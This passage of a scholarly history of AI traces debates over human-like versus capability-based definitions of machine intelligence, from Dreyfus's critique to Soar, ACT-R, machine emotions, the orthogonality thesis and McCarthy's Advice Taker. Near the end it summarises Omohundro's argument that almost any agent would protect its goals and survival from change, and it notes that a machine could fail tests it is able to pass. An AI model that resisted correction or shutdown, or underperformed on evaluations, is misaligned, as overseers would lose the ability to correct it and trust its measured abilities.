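In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman published *Computers and Thought*, the first widely read anthology of the field. Its two main parts covered artificial intelligence and the simulation of cognitive processes. The editors put a paper on the Logic Theorist in the first part and the paper comparing GPS with the student in the second. The same three men had worked on both programs, so the division reflected different aims rather than rival camps.

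The anthology also included an essay by Paul Armer of RAND on people's attitudes to intelligent machines. Armer described intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions and compared it to flight. Aeroplanes are better at some aspects of flight, such as speed, while birds are better at others, such as landing on a branch. On this view, there is no single point at which a machine equals people, because it may be far ahead on one dimension and far behind on another. Its position also doesn't depend on whether it reaches it the way a person would. Armer accepted that machines might have some limit, but saw no evidence that those of his day were close to it.

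Minsky divided the field into three approaches in his introduction to *Semantic Information Processing* (1968). The first, which grew out of cybernetics, was to look for simple basic principles from which an intelligent system might organise itself. The second was to model human thought, which Minsky treated as related to AI but separate from it. The third, which he called artificial intelligence, was to build intelligent machines without any commitment to making them simple, biological or humanlike.

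Newell did not accept this boundary. His 1982 history includes a table of 36 issues that had divided researchers, with approximate dates. One entry, "Simulation versus Engineering Analysis", starts in 1955, has no end date and carries the comment "Divides AI". Of the nine issues he dated to 1955, it was the only one that he considered purely internal to the field. The others separated AI from its neighbours. Newell warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history, and he had spent much of his career on simulation, so he had an obvious interest in counting it as part of AI.

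Newell also observed that most researchers who looked to people for guidance relied on casual observation and introspection, using the human mind as a source of good ideas. Only a few, usually with strong interests in psychology, compared their programs with experimental data. He did not think the issue had ever caused a crisis. Researchers found their niche and stayed there, with only a superficial understanding of how the others worked. This may be why the field could go on for so long without deciding what "as intelligent as a person" meant. A program that played better chess could count as progress toward either general capability or human-like cognition, as long as no one asked how it chose its moves.

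### Dreyfus's challenge

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world chess champion, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of statements about programs. He evidently expected both predictions to come true together. Two years before the deadline, Dreyfus wrote that he expected both to fail. He pointed out that in October 1960 the chess program written by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

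Dreyfus saw that evidence against GPS was not evidence against AI. Even if people don't think in the small, definite steps of a program, a program might still get the same results by other means. He argued that this was impossible for most everyday activities, because a machine needs human ways of handling information even to take in the problem. If he was right, the distinction between capability and process definitions would make little practical difference, because no machine could do everything a person does without being human-like in at least these respects.

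Dreyfus argued that people handle information in three ways that programs do not. People take account of things at the edge of their attention, which he called fringe consciousness. They grasp which features of a problem are essential, and they can leave a meaning vague until they need to make it precise. His best example of fringe consciousness came from one of Newell and Simon's transcripts, in which a chess player mentions noticing an undefended rook and only then starts to work out moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a player considers fewer than a hundred positions before moving, so this player could hardly have found the rook by checking every piece and its defenders in turn. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working out of moves "counting out", and maintained that chess programs could do only the counting out.

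He used the example of betting on horses to show that this was a problem for AI as well as for psychology. Age, jockey and past results usually matter most, but a race may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody can list all the facts that might be relevant. If the machine examines them one by one, it will never finish, and if it leaves some out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. The second half of this dilemma is weak, because people overlook such facts too. A machine that won as often as ordinary punters would be human-level at betting compared with them, even if it lost some bets that one of them would have won.

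Dreyfus made a stronger argument about language. A word's meaning depends on the words around it, and their meanings depend partly on that word. A program that must fix each word's exact meaning before using it would therefore need to know the meanings of the others first. People avoid this circularity because they never make everything precise. He thought only a machine entirely different from a digital computer could do the same.

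He sorted intelligent activities into four areas by how far digital computers could handle them. The last column lists what machines have done since.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's view in 1965 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association, where meaning is irrelevant | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Programs already did this |
| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, checkers, the logic Wang mechanised | Programmable | Programs have solved checkers completely |
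| Complex formal systems | Chess, go | Programmable only to a small extent | Programs beat the best human players at both |
| Non-formal activities | Riddles, translation in context, recognising distorted patterns | Not programmable | Neural networks running on digital computers do all three |

Wang's theorem prover supported Dreyfus's case. Dreyfus said that programs without heuristics had matched or beaten heuristic ones in every comparison, and he thought heuristics were a handicap in simple formal systems. He inferred that machines do best when they are least like people, but he expected this advantage to run out quickly.

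An early reply to Dreyfus came in a game of chess, which he lost in 1967 to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. AI researchers enjoyed this, but Dreyfus had correctly said that the programs of 1965 played badly. Newell and Simon later defended their view of the mind as a manipulator of symbols mainly by citing results from programs and psychological research. They also cited as "negative evidence" the fact that nobody had offered a specific alternative. The lack of an alternative is a reason to keep working on a hypothesis, but a poor reason to believe it.

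Simon and the psychologist William Chase gave a better answer to the point about the rook. In 1973 they reported that a chess master who looks at a position from a real game for five seconds can put back far more of the pieces than a beginner can. When the pieces are placed at random, most of the advantage disappears. Masters therefore recognise familiar groups of pieces rather than simply having better memories. Simon and Chase thought masters must know tens of thousands of these groups. Dreyfus was right that players do something besides counting out, but a program can also store patterns and link them to promising moves. The fact that people zero in therefore does not show that no program could.

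Chess computers came to beat the best human players without doing much to zero in on promising moves. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it could examine about 200 million positions a second. It used a good deal of chess knowledge to judge them, but it was not a plausible theory of how Kasparov thought. Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion came true thirty years late, and the method contributed almost nothing to psychology.

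AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is closer to what Dreyfus described. A neural network takes in the whole board and proposes a few promising moves, and a search then works out where they lead. This resembles zeroing in followed by counting out. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as the conventional program it defeated, but that was still tens of thousands, whereas a person considers perhaps a hundred in an entire turn. It also learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Whether its method is human-like depends on how abstractly one describes it.

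The same is true of language. A current language model represents every word as a long list of numbers and adjusts each list many times based on the words around it, rather than fixing the meaning of one word before going on to the next. Meanings can start out vague and become more definite together, so the circle Dreyfus described is not an obstacle. The model does all this with ordinary arithmetic on digital computers. Dreyfus was wrong to think that a discrete machine cannot tolerate ambiguity, because a calculation with definite steps can represent something ambiguous.

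Dreyfus changed his position before these systems existed. By 1992, in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he was arguing only against the attempt to produce general intelligence from facts and rules. He called this a degenerating research programme, one that begins with impressive results in a small area and then stalls when people try to extend it. He conceded that nobody had proved it impossible. He thought the main trouble was common sense, which he had come to regard as a kind of know-how. He argued that a beginner at chess follows rules but an expert sees what to do, and that we have no more reason to suppose the expert is still following the rules unconsciously than to suppose a cyclist is using invisible training wheels.

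He now welcomed neural networks, because they learn from examples of situations and responses without anyone having to write down the rules. They ran on the same computers he had dismissed in 1965, but the hardware no longer mattered to him. Evidence since 1992 largely supports this narrower claim. The systems with the widest range of abilities have learned them from examples, and nobody has built one of comparable breadth by writing rules for everyday knowledge.

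That still does not show that broad capability needs human forms of thought. AlphaZero's network has something like fringe consciousness if the term only means letting the whole situation influence what one attends to. If it means what a person experiences when a rook catches their eye, no one has shown that a machine needs it to play well or to do anything else. Dreyfus also held that people decide what is essential based on needs they may not be able to state, an idea close to the psychologist Ulric Neisser's complaint that programs lacked human motives.

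### From programs to architectures

Researchers continued to simulate human cognition, but they changed what they built because writing a separate program for each task left them too much freedom. A programmer could always add whatever mechanism the latest transcript seemed to require. Newell also complained in 1973 that psychologists were using dichotomies, such as whether a process was serial or parallel, as substitutes for theories. He thought they could keep settling such questions one at a time without ever learning how a whole mind worked.

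Newell's remedy was a cognitive architecture, a single set of mechanisms that had to serve for every task. An architecture specifies a system's memories, the cycle by which it decides what to do next, and how it learns. To model a new task, the researcher may add knowledge but not change the mechanisms. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), based on lectures he gave at Harvard in 1987, Newell argued that psychology had enough data to attempt theories of this breadth. His candidate was Soar, which he had developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. The University at Buffalo's *GPS* (2002), a page of course notes, lists Soar as a descendant of the General Problem Solver.

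In Newell's version of Soar, long-term knowledge consists entirely of if-then rules, and a working memory holds the current situation. In each cycle, all the rules whose conditions are met fire together and propose or compare possible actions, and a fixed procedure then selects one. If the rules do not settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse and automatically sets up a subgoal to resolve it. When Soar resolves the impasse, it stores the result as a new rule, a process called chunking, so that the impasse does not occur next time. For example, a system that had to count to add 4 and 3 would afterwards produce 7 without counting.

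Because the mechanisms are fixed, they make predictions about people. Newell estimated that an elementary decision takes a person about a tenth of a second, so the number of cycles that Soar needs for a simple task gives an approximate reaction time. Chunking should make performance faster with practice, and it should match the particular way in which people speed up. For many skills, the time *T* needed after *N* trials roughly follows a power law:

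*T* = *B* *N*^(−α)

where *B* is the time taken on the first trial and α measures how fast the person improves. If α is 0.3, every doubling of practice cuts the time by about 19 percent, so the gains come quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Newell also used Soar to explain errors, such as the wrong conclusions that people draw from syllogisms. This is a much harder set of requirements than the ones GPS faced, since the same cycle had to account for reaction times, practice and reasoning.

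ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, makes more detailed commitments about memory. It has separate modules for vision, hand movements, goals and stored facts. Each can pass on only a small amount of information at a time, and a central system fires one rule at a time, taking about 50 milliseconds for each. How easily the system can recall a fact depends on its activation, which rises each time the fact is used and then fades. The basic part of the activation is:

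*A* = ln(Σ *t*ₖ^(−*d*))

Here *t*ₖ is the number of seconds since the *k*th use of the fact, and *d* is a decay rate, which modellers usually leave at 0.5. Retrieving the fact takes *F* e^(−*A*), where *F* is a scaling constant. If somebody has used a fact only once, 4 seconds ago, the sum is 4^(−0.5), or 0.5, and retrieval takes 2*F*. If that single use was 100 seconds ago, the sum is 0.1 and retrieval takes 10*F*. When the activation falls below a threshold, the system fails to recall the fact, and because activation also varies at random, it sometimes retrieves a similar but wrong one. The same equations therefore have to fit how long people take, how often they forget, which mistakes they make, and how all of these change with practice. Anderson's group later added brain imaging, predicting which regions would be active as each module worked.

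An engineer would have no reason to build a memory like this. A computer can keep every fact indefinitely and look it up equally fast every time. Clerk, the imaginary machine that compares each new case with millions of stored ones, depends on this ability.

Fixed architectures reduce the tailoring of programs to their data but do not remove it. Researchers still write the rules for each task by hand, and they can usually adjust a few of the constants. Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler, two psychologists, argued in 2000 that a good fit proves little unless one also knows which results the theory would have ruled out. A model that could have matched almost any pattern of reaction times is not supported by matching the real one. The evidence is more convincing when modellers keep the constants from earlier experiments and predict the results of a new one. Most of the tasks are also short and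 take place in a laboratory, and a collection of accurate models of people recalling lists, solving equations and pressing keys is not a machine that can do everything those people can do.

Soar was used on both sides of Newell's division. In 1997, five years after his death, Soar programs flew simulated aircraft in a large American military exercise, standing in for human pilots. To be useful, they had to make tactical decisions as trained pilots would, but they didn't have to forget things at the rate people do. Laird has since added new kinds of memory and learning to the architecture, and has used it to control robots and computer game characters, where the main test is whether they perform their tasks.

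## Did it need human motives and feelings?

Soar and ACT-R model how people remember, decide and improve with practice, but they have little to offer on why people want to do any of it. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had already complained about this gap. In *The Imitation of Man by Machine*, an article in *Science* in January 1963, he wrote that anyone who expects machines to think as people do has misunderstood human thought. He listed three features of it that he found in no program, existing or planned:

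- Human thinking is part of a cumulative process of growth and development.
- It begins in close association with emotions and feelings, and never entirely loses that association.
- Almost everything people do, including thinking, serves several motives at once.

The General Problem Solver lacked all three. It had one top goal and carried nothing over from one problem to the next. The student who worked on the same problems may have had other motives too, such as looking clever or finishing in time for lunch.

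Neisser accepted that these defects did not matter in technical work, where success is fairly easy to specify. He thought they would matter a great deal if people let computers make social decisions, because the standards for a good social decision are as mixed as human motives. His argument was therefore mainly about whether programs were human-like. It applied to their capability only in fields where success means satisfying many human purposes together.

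### Simon's interrupt system

Herbert Simon responded to Neisser's challenge in a lecture at Harvard that March. In the published version, *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967), he conceded that Neisser had described the existing programs correctly, but he thought a program could have emotions and several motives without any change to its basic design. He said he was discussing human behaviour, not the capabilities of computers, and he left growth for another paper.

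The design was a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time. Simon thought the human brain worked this way whenever a task needed attention, handling perhaps seven familiar symbols in a tenth of a second. A hierarchy of goals directs the processor. The program "walk to the 1400 block" calls the programs "walk the length of a block" and "cross an intersection", which call single steps. Every step serves the goal at the top, which makes such a system look single-minded.

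Simon proposed two ways for a program to serve several motives. It can queue its goals and deal with them in turn, provided it has rules for when to leave each one. It might stop when it has succeeded, when the result is good enough, when time has run out or when it has tried everything it knows. Or it can attach several conditions to one goal. For example, a hungry gentleman wants to eat legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork, in his dinner jacket. Simon saw no need to single out one of these conditions as the real goal. Chess programs of the time already weighed the safety of their pieces against control of the centre.

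A queue is no use in an emergency, however, so the system also needs a way to interrupt itself. Part of it must watch for trouble almost continuously and be able to set the current program aside. For example, a warehouse robot that is counting stock might have a number representing its need to recharge. The number rises by one point a minute and now stands at 130, and the battery will be flat when it reaches 240.

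1. With only a queue, the robot finishes the count before it recharges. If the count takes another 90 minutes, the number reaches 220 and the robot still gets to the charger. If the count takes another 120 minutes, the battery dies after 110.
2. With an interrupt set at 200, the robot stops counting after 70 minutes, records which shelf it has reached, recharges and then resumes.
3. A forklift reverses towards the robot and will hit it in four seconds. The robot checks its surroundings ten times a second, so it notices almost at once, abandons the count and moves away, which takes three seconds.

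When the forklift appears, the interrupt acts on the robot much as fear acts on a person. Simon noted that a sudden, intense stimulus replaces people's current goals with new ones, arouses the body and produces a feeling. He thought the feeling probably came from the bodily arousal. His theory covered only the change of goals, which he regarded as mostly useful. The change becomes harmful when the stimulus keeps interrupting the response to it. If the alarm made the robot restart its escape every second, the robot would never complete the three-second move.

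The theory also helps explain when people get emotional. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road. With practice, he learns a single program for talking while keeping his balance, and both the interruptions and the emotion diminish. Other people are the least predictable part of most surroundings, which would explain why being around them stirs up so much feeling, and why a salesman finds customers less stressful as he gains experience. Simon admitted that the theory does not predict whether social life should become more or less emotional with age, because people learn both to notice more signals and to anticipate them.

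Emotion must involve more than interruption. An ordinary computer interrupts its work when somebody presses a key, and nobody thinks it feels an emotion when it does. Simon himself doubted that the theory covered the emotion of listening to music. The theory also fell short of what Neisser had asked for, because he thought feeling was present in thinking from the start, whereas in Simon's system emotion mostly interrupts thinking from outside and redirects it. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa made a similar point about robots in a 2017 article quoted by MindBlog (2017). He argued that emotion and motivation should influence every component of an intelligent system, and that treating emotion as an add-on was a mistake.

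### Hot cognition

The social psychologist Robert Abelson came closer to Neisser's idea. According to *Critical/cognition* (Wilson, 1999), he complained in 1963 that computer modelling had no provision for "hot" cognition, meaning thought about things people have strong feelings about. Researchers had confined themselves to the "cold cognition" of problem solving.

Abelson's own program, which he described with J. Douglas Carroll in 1965, modelled the beliefs of "a well-known right-winger". According to Grand Text Auto's *EP 4.3* (2008), Abelson later confirmed that this was Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964. For each person, country or action in its memory, the program stored a number for how favourably Goldwater was supposed to regard it. The user typed in a claim and its source, for example that Adlai Stevenson, a liberal Democrat, had said Cuba threatened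 Latin America.

The program's response depended on these numbers. If a trusted source reported that a good actor had done a good thing, the program expressed joy and stored the claim. If a good actor had done something bad, it tried to deny the claim by searching its memory for evidence of the opposite. If a bad actor had done something good, it rationalised the deed by finding somebody else who controlled the actor, treating the deed as an accidental by-product of something else, or finding a later consequence that fitted the actor better. Abelson and Carroll illustrated the last method with the unwelcome fact "My simulation produced silly results", which the program could excuse on the grounds that silly results enrich one's understanding.

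Feeling determines which conclusion this program searches for. People recognisably do the same, but it makes the program worse at finding out what is true. An engineer would want to remove this habit, but then, as with Mirror's mistakes, the program would no longer be a faithful model. Abelson's group also tried to check the model against people. The program generalised more readily from one action to similar actions than from one person to similar people. Grand Text Auto reports that human subjects leaned slightly the same way, which is weak support for one of the program's many rules.

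Few others followed him. Newell's 1982 table of issues includes "Reason versus Emotion and Feeling", but he thought the subject got little attention because most AI researchers were engineers at heart and wanted machines with useful abilities such as problem solving and learning. He noted that Abelson was one of the few social psychologists associated with the field and had presented his paper at a psychology conference.

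### Would robots have emotions anyway?

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, and his colleague Monica Croucher thought engineers would end up with emotional machines whether they wanted them or not. *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) described emotions as processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact, as when the violation of one motive, real or imagined, disturbs the processes that serve another. In *Emotions*, Sloman (1990) summarised the argument and credited its central idea to Simon. He argued that an intelligent agent needs certain mechanisms to cope with limited resources, many changing motives and an unpredictable world, and that these mechanisms are "incidentally" capable of producing emotional states.

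In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) designed an imaginary nursery to show what such an agent would need. A robot nursemaid looks after robot babies, which can fall into ditches, run out of battery, fall ill or start hitting each other if they are overcrowded. The nursemaid can't move. It receives signals from simpler robots called nannies and sends them instructions, but it can't think about every signal at once. Each new motive therefore gets a quick, rough score for importance and urgency, which Beaudoin and Sloman call its insistence. While the nursemaid is busy with something important, a filter keeps out motives with low scores. For example, it should hold back a motive to recharge a half-empty battery but let through a motive to save a baby at the edge of a ditch.

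The scores have to be calculated quickly, so they will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a baby has died and the nursemaid has concluded that nothing more can be done. If the motive to save the baby still scores highly, that motive will keep getting past the filter and disrupting plans for the other babies. This state would somewhat resemble grief, although nobody designed the nursemaid to grieve. The filter and the scores are useful, but Sloman saw the emotion as only a side effect, whereas Simon had treated emotional interruption as useful in itself.

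Sloman thought such a machine would feel its emotions only if it also monitored its own states. It would not have the full human range, because nausea or being startled would need a body like ours or a simulation of one. But he thought a mind with hardly any body could look forward excitedly to a mathematical discovery and be disappointed when the proof failed.

John McCarthy disagreed in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995). He argued that robots would need to know a good deal about their own thinking to do what people asked of them. But in a section headed "Robots Should Not be Equipped with Human-like Emotions", he argued that human emotions and motives were probably far from anything designers would want. He supposed that brain chemistry lets whole classes of ideas into human consciousness together, so that an angry person thinks of the offender and of ways to attack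 him. An engineer could imitate this by giving a robot a number for its level of fear and letting the number control which facts it retrieved. He thought this would take special effort and would not happen as a by-product of intelligence.

McCarthy also thought that giving robots human-like motives and feelings would be a bad idea. He argued that a robot should weigh responding to danger against its other goals, because reacting without doing so is panic. He also did not want robots to keep goals that had outlived their purpose, as people do when they learn a rule in childhood to please their parents and obey it for life. If robots looked sad or angry, people would start treating them as persons, which he thought would further complicate an already complicated society.

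The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. McCarthy argued against giving robots emotions like ours, and Sloman agreed that many of those depend on having a body. They differed over whether a robot could rank its goals calmly. McCarthy assumed that it could, but ranking takes time, and the nursemaid doesn't have enough. A faster machine would need rough scores less often, so the side effects Sloman predicted should become rarer as computers speed up, unless the machine's responsibilities grow just as quickly.

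### Three claims about motives

People who argue about whether an intelligent machine needs motives may be defending any of three claims:

- An intelligent system needs motives of some kind.
- It needs the motives that people have.
- Human motives will arise in any sufficiently intelligent system, even if nobody puts them there.

It is hard to deny that an intelligent system needs some kind of motive. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent with no motivation would do nothing, not even learn. Newell thought that intelligence presupposes purpose, because a system can only demonstrate intelligence by accomplishing harder and harder tasks. But a motive in this sense can be minimal. Simon used "motivation" for whatever controls a system's attention at a given moment. By that standard, even the imaginary machine Clerk has motives, because its program steers it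 towards accounts that balance.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden said in a 2018 lecture that robots would not take over, because they do not care. Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018) agrees that no current computer has anything quite like human motivation, but finds no convincing reason in the lecture why a computer never could. In any case, a machine can pursue a result effectively without caring about it, as chess programs do when they beat people.

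The best evidence that intelligence needs human feelings comes from brain injuries. In 1994 the neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with frontal lobe damage who still did well on intelligence tests but had lost much of their emotional response and made ruinous decisions about money and work. He proposed that emotion is necessary for rational thought. Wilson reports that Rosalind Picard of MIT drew on this idea to argue that machines would need something like emotions to be properly intelligent. The injuries suggest that human reasoning depends on emotion, but a machine with a different design may not need it, just as an electric car doesn't need the spark plugs that a petrol car does.

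Marvin Minsky criticized the general form of this argument in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982). He suggested taking any sentence like "computers can't do this, because they have no feelings" and changing the reason to "all they can do is execute incredibly intricate processes, perhaps millions at a time". The sentence is then no longer convincing. This shows that the argument relies on a poor idea of what computers do, but not that feelings are unnecessary. Minsky took seriously the possibility that intelligence requires feelings, and wrote in 1986 that the real question was whether machines could be intelligent without any emotions.

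The idea that human motives would arise without being designed in has less support. Sloman and Croucher argued only for emotional states of some kind. Armstrong makes a different argument, taken from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that an agent with almost any set of values has a reason to protect them from change, because it would stop pursuing them if they changed. Omohundro argued similarly that almost any agent has a reason to protect its own survival. The behaviour would look like human self-preservation, but the agent would value survival only as a means to its goal, and would give it up whenever doing so served that goal better.

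Current language models are a more direct example. Because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, they can express boredom, affection or fear without anyone having written rules for it. There would be no reason to expect the same of a system that became equally capable in another way, such as by playing games against itself.

### Competence without human goals

From about 2000, writers concerned about the risks of advanced AI turned the separation of ability from motive into a general principle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned repeatedly against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics to nonhuman things. In a 2008 book chapter, he explained that the habit is strong because people predict each other by imagining what they would do themselves. This works because all humans have nearly the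 same brain and the same basic emotions, so they rarely notice that they are making an assumption. His example was the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had assumed that a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find her attractive.

Yudkowsky argues that human minds occupy a tiny region in the space of possible minds, so a machine would not resent or love its makers unless something in its design or training produced that feeling. The warning applies equally to people who expect a clever machine to be kind and to people who expect it to crave power like a dictator.

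In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the principle the orthogonality thesis. Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, so one can move along either without moving along the other. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something the agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. One of his examples was an artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

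A standard formula from decision theory shows why the two might come apart. An ideal agent picks the action *a* that makes this sum largest:

Σₒ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*)

*P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and *U*(*o*) is how much the agent values that outcome. Suppose an agent predicts that in a day it could either count two million grains of sand on a beach or treat thirty patients in a clinic. It goes to the beach if *U* is the number of grains counted, and to the clinic if *U* is the number of patients treated. Its intelligence lies in its predictions, which are the same in both cases.

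Some philosophers object that certain beliefs are motivating in themselves. If moral truths exist and nobody can fully grasp one without being moved by it, a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover them and give up a goal like counting sand. *Superintelligence 9*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, discusses three replies. The machine's other desires might be stronger than its moral ones. It might be excellent at planning and still never form the true moral beliefs, just as evolution, according to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, could favour useful beliefs that are false. Or it might have nothing that corresponds to beliefs and desires. A firm believer in moral truth will reject the first reply, on the grounds that real moral knowledge would overwhelm every other desire. But the objection then depends on two contested claims about ethics, so an engineer could hardly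 rely on it.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that warnings about superintelligent machines use "intelligence" in two senses. In the thesis it means skill at reaching given goals, but the machine that outwits everybody is supposed to have general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. It is then unclear why such a machine would never ask this about sand. One answer is that it might ask and be satisfied, since it would have to judge the goal by the values it already had. As Neisser's point about multiple motives would suggest, people who reason their way out of an aim usually do so because it conflicts with their other aims, and a machine with a single goal would have no other aims.

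One can also accept the thesis and doubt its practical importance. Bostrom's claim is about what could exist, and the formula describes an ideal agent whose values are stored apart from its predictions. Training a neural network does not produce two separate parts, and the same training that makes the network more capable also shapes what it tends to do. A real system's goals then depend on how people built it, and the thesis does not specify them.

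If a machine could, even just in principle, match people at every task while wanting nothing that a person wants, then human motives are part of being human-like, and a definition based on capability can omit them. Most founders had already left them out. Turing did not assume that his child machine had feelings, and in 1965 his wartime colleague I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" only by its intellectual activities. The later writers gave a reason for the omission, but they also worried about it, because a machine could meet the definition and still be indifferent to people.

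Even so, such a machine would need to understand human motives. To negotiate a divorce settlement or comfort a patient, it would have to predict what would hurt and what would help. Neisser thought programs were too shallow for social tasks of this sort. A machine might manage them with an accurate model of feelings it did not share, much as a doctor can treat a phobia without having it. Leaving motives out of the definition also makes capability harder to test, because an examiner sees only what a machine does, and a machine with no interest in the test could fail questions it was able to answer.

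## How broad did its abilities have to be?

A capability definition that leaves out motives still has to specify which abilities count. Turing had written of "all purely intellectual fields", and the Dartmouth proposal referred to every feature of intelligence, but nobody could check a machine against these phrases. McCarthy was one of the first to be more definite, though he listed no tasks. He wanted a machine that could take on a new task as soon as somebody told it the relevant facts.

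### The Advice Taker

McCarthy presented his plan for such a machine, the Advice Taker, at a symposium at the National Physical Laboratory in November 1958. The paper, "Programs with Common Sense", came out in the proceedings the following year. In a progress report at MIT, McCarthy and Minsky described the Advice Taker as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. Ordinary programs consist of imperative sentences, which are orders such as "add these two numbers". A declarative sentence states a fact, such as "the car is at home". McCarthy preferred facts because one fact can serve many purposes, and the person who supplies it doesn't need to know how the machine will use it.

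His example was a trip to the airport. The user tells the machine, in logical notation, roughly the following:

1. I am at my desk. The desk and the car are at home.
2. Home and the airport are in the same county.
3. I can walk between any two places at home. If I am in the car, I can drive between any two places in the county.
4. I want to be at the airport.

A general program for drawing conclusions then works out that walking to the car and driving would achieve the goal, so the first step is to walk to the car. If the car were at a garage down the road, the user would change the fact about the car's location, perhaps add another about how to get there, and leave the program unchanged.

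By McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and what it already knows. He did not say how wide was sufficient. He measured breadth by the variety of facts a machine could use, which is harder to count than tasks but perhaps closer to what makes people versatile.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said the paper belonged in the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas, a periodical that I. J. Good had recently proposed. Bar-Hillel asked why the machine should not call a taxi or cancel the flight. The objection was fair, because whether it is sensible to drive depends on many facts that the user did not think to mention. Dreyfus's horse race posed the same problem. McCarthy, who had a design but no working program, spent much of the rest of his career on it.

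### Any work a man can do

Simon used the range of human abilities as his standard. In a 1957 talk, he said that in "a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". In a 1960 essay, best known from his 1965 book, he wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do".

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some manual work on rough ground and services that depend on meeting face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage at something that machines do better. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 invoices or clear 6 metres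 of ditch, while a man can check 10 invoices or clear 5 metres. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to clear a metre it could check about 17 invoices, while the man could check only 2 in the time he takes. An owner with too few machines to do everything will therefore have the man clear the ditch. Simon's qualification concerned which work employers would give machines, so the passage is consistent with machines that can do any work, although it was badly wrong as a forecast of what they could do.

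Good set a higher standard than Simon. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is well above human level, since the machine must outdo the best person at each activity. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. His argument depends only on that one activity. A machine that designed other machines brilliantly but could not follow a novel would start the same process, unless design requires all other intellectual abilities.

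Good kept changing his predicted dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or sometime between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he proposed to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, enlarge it until it matched a baby, and then educate it. He expected this to lead to an explosion in science by 1978, at a cost of 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or between about $50 million and $5 billion. By 1970 he was predicting an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

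In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, "play office politics", tell jokes and get into fights. This list is broader than Turing's, since greasing a car and fighting need a body, and office politics needs colleagues. The comparison is also with an average person, which Simon and Good did not specify.

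Minsky vehemently denied the quotation in *Life*, and much later called it "made up". Darrach's article gives good reason to believe him. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, referred to "Ronald Turing", and imagined the robot exploring the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Muehlhauser quotes one of the robot's makers, Bert Raphael, as saying that Darrach described demonstrations that never took place. Minsky said he had agreed with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take anything from four to four hundred years. McCarthy was giving ranges like that by 1972, though the earliest endorsement by Minsky that Muehlhauser found dates from 1981. The timetable in *Life* was probably invented, but Minsky was optimistic about AI, and had written in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside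 the machine's realm.

### What generality cost the General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon gave their most careful statement of breadth in a lecture published in 1976. They proposed that a physical symbol system, a machine that stores and transforms structures made of symbols, has the necessary and sufficient means for "general intelligent action". By this they meant "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". In any real situation, such a system could act in ways that suited its own ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. The definition covers the whole variety of situations that people cope with instead of listing tasks. Newell and Simon did not specify the limits, so the definition is much clearer about the range of abilities required than about their level.

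Newell already had some experience of how hard it was to give a program broad abilities. In a 1969 book, he and George Ernst reported testing GPS's single method, reducing differences, on eleven kinds of task. These included the Tower of Hanoi, simple integrals, proofs in logic, parsing sentences, continuing a series of letters, and getting missionaries and cannibals across a river without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. GPS could do at least easy versions of all of them except crossing each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, which is impossible.

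One task was to get exactly two gallons into a five-gallon jug, using only that jug, an eight-gallon jug and a tap. Ernst and Newell first had to describe the puzzle in a form that GPS could use. They represented each situation by the amounts in the two jugs, listed the permitted moves, and specified which differences from the goal mattered. A solution then looks like this, with the smaller jug first:

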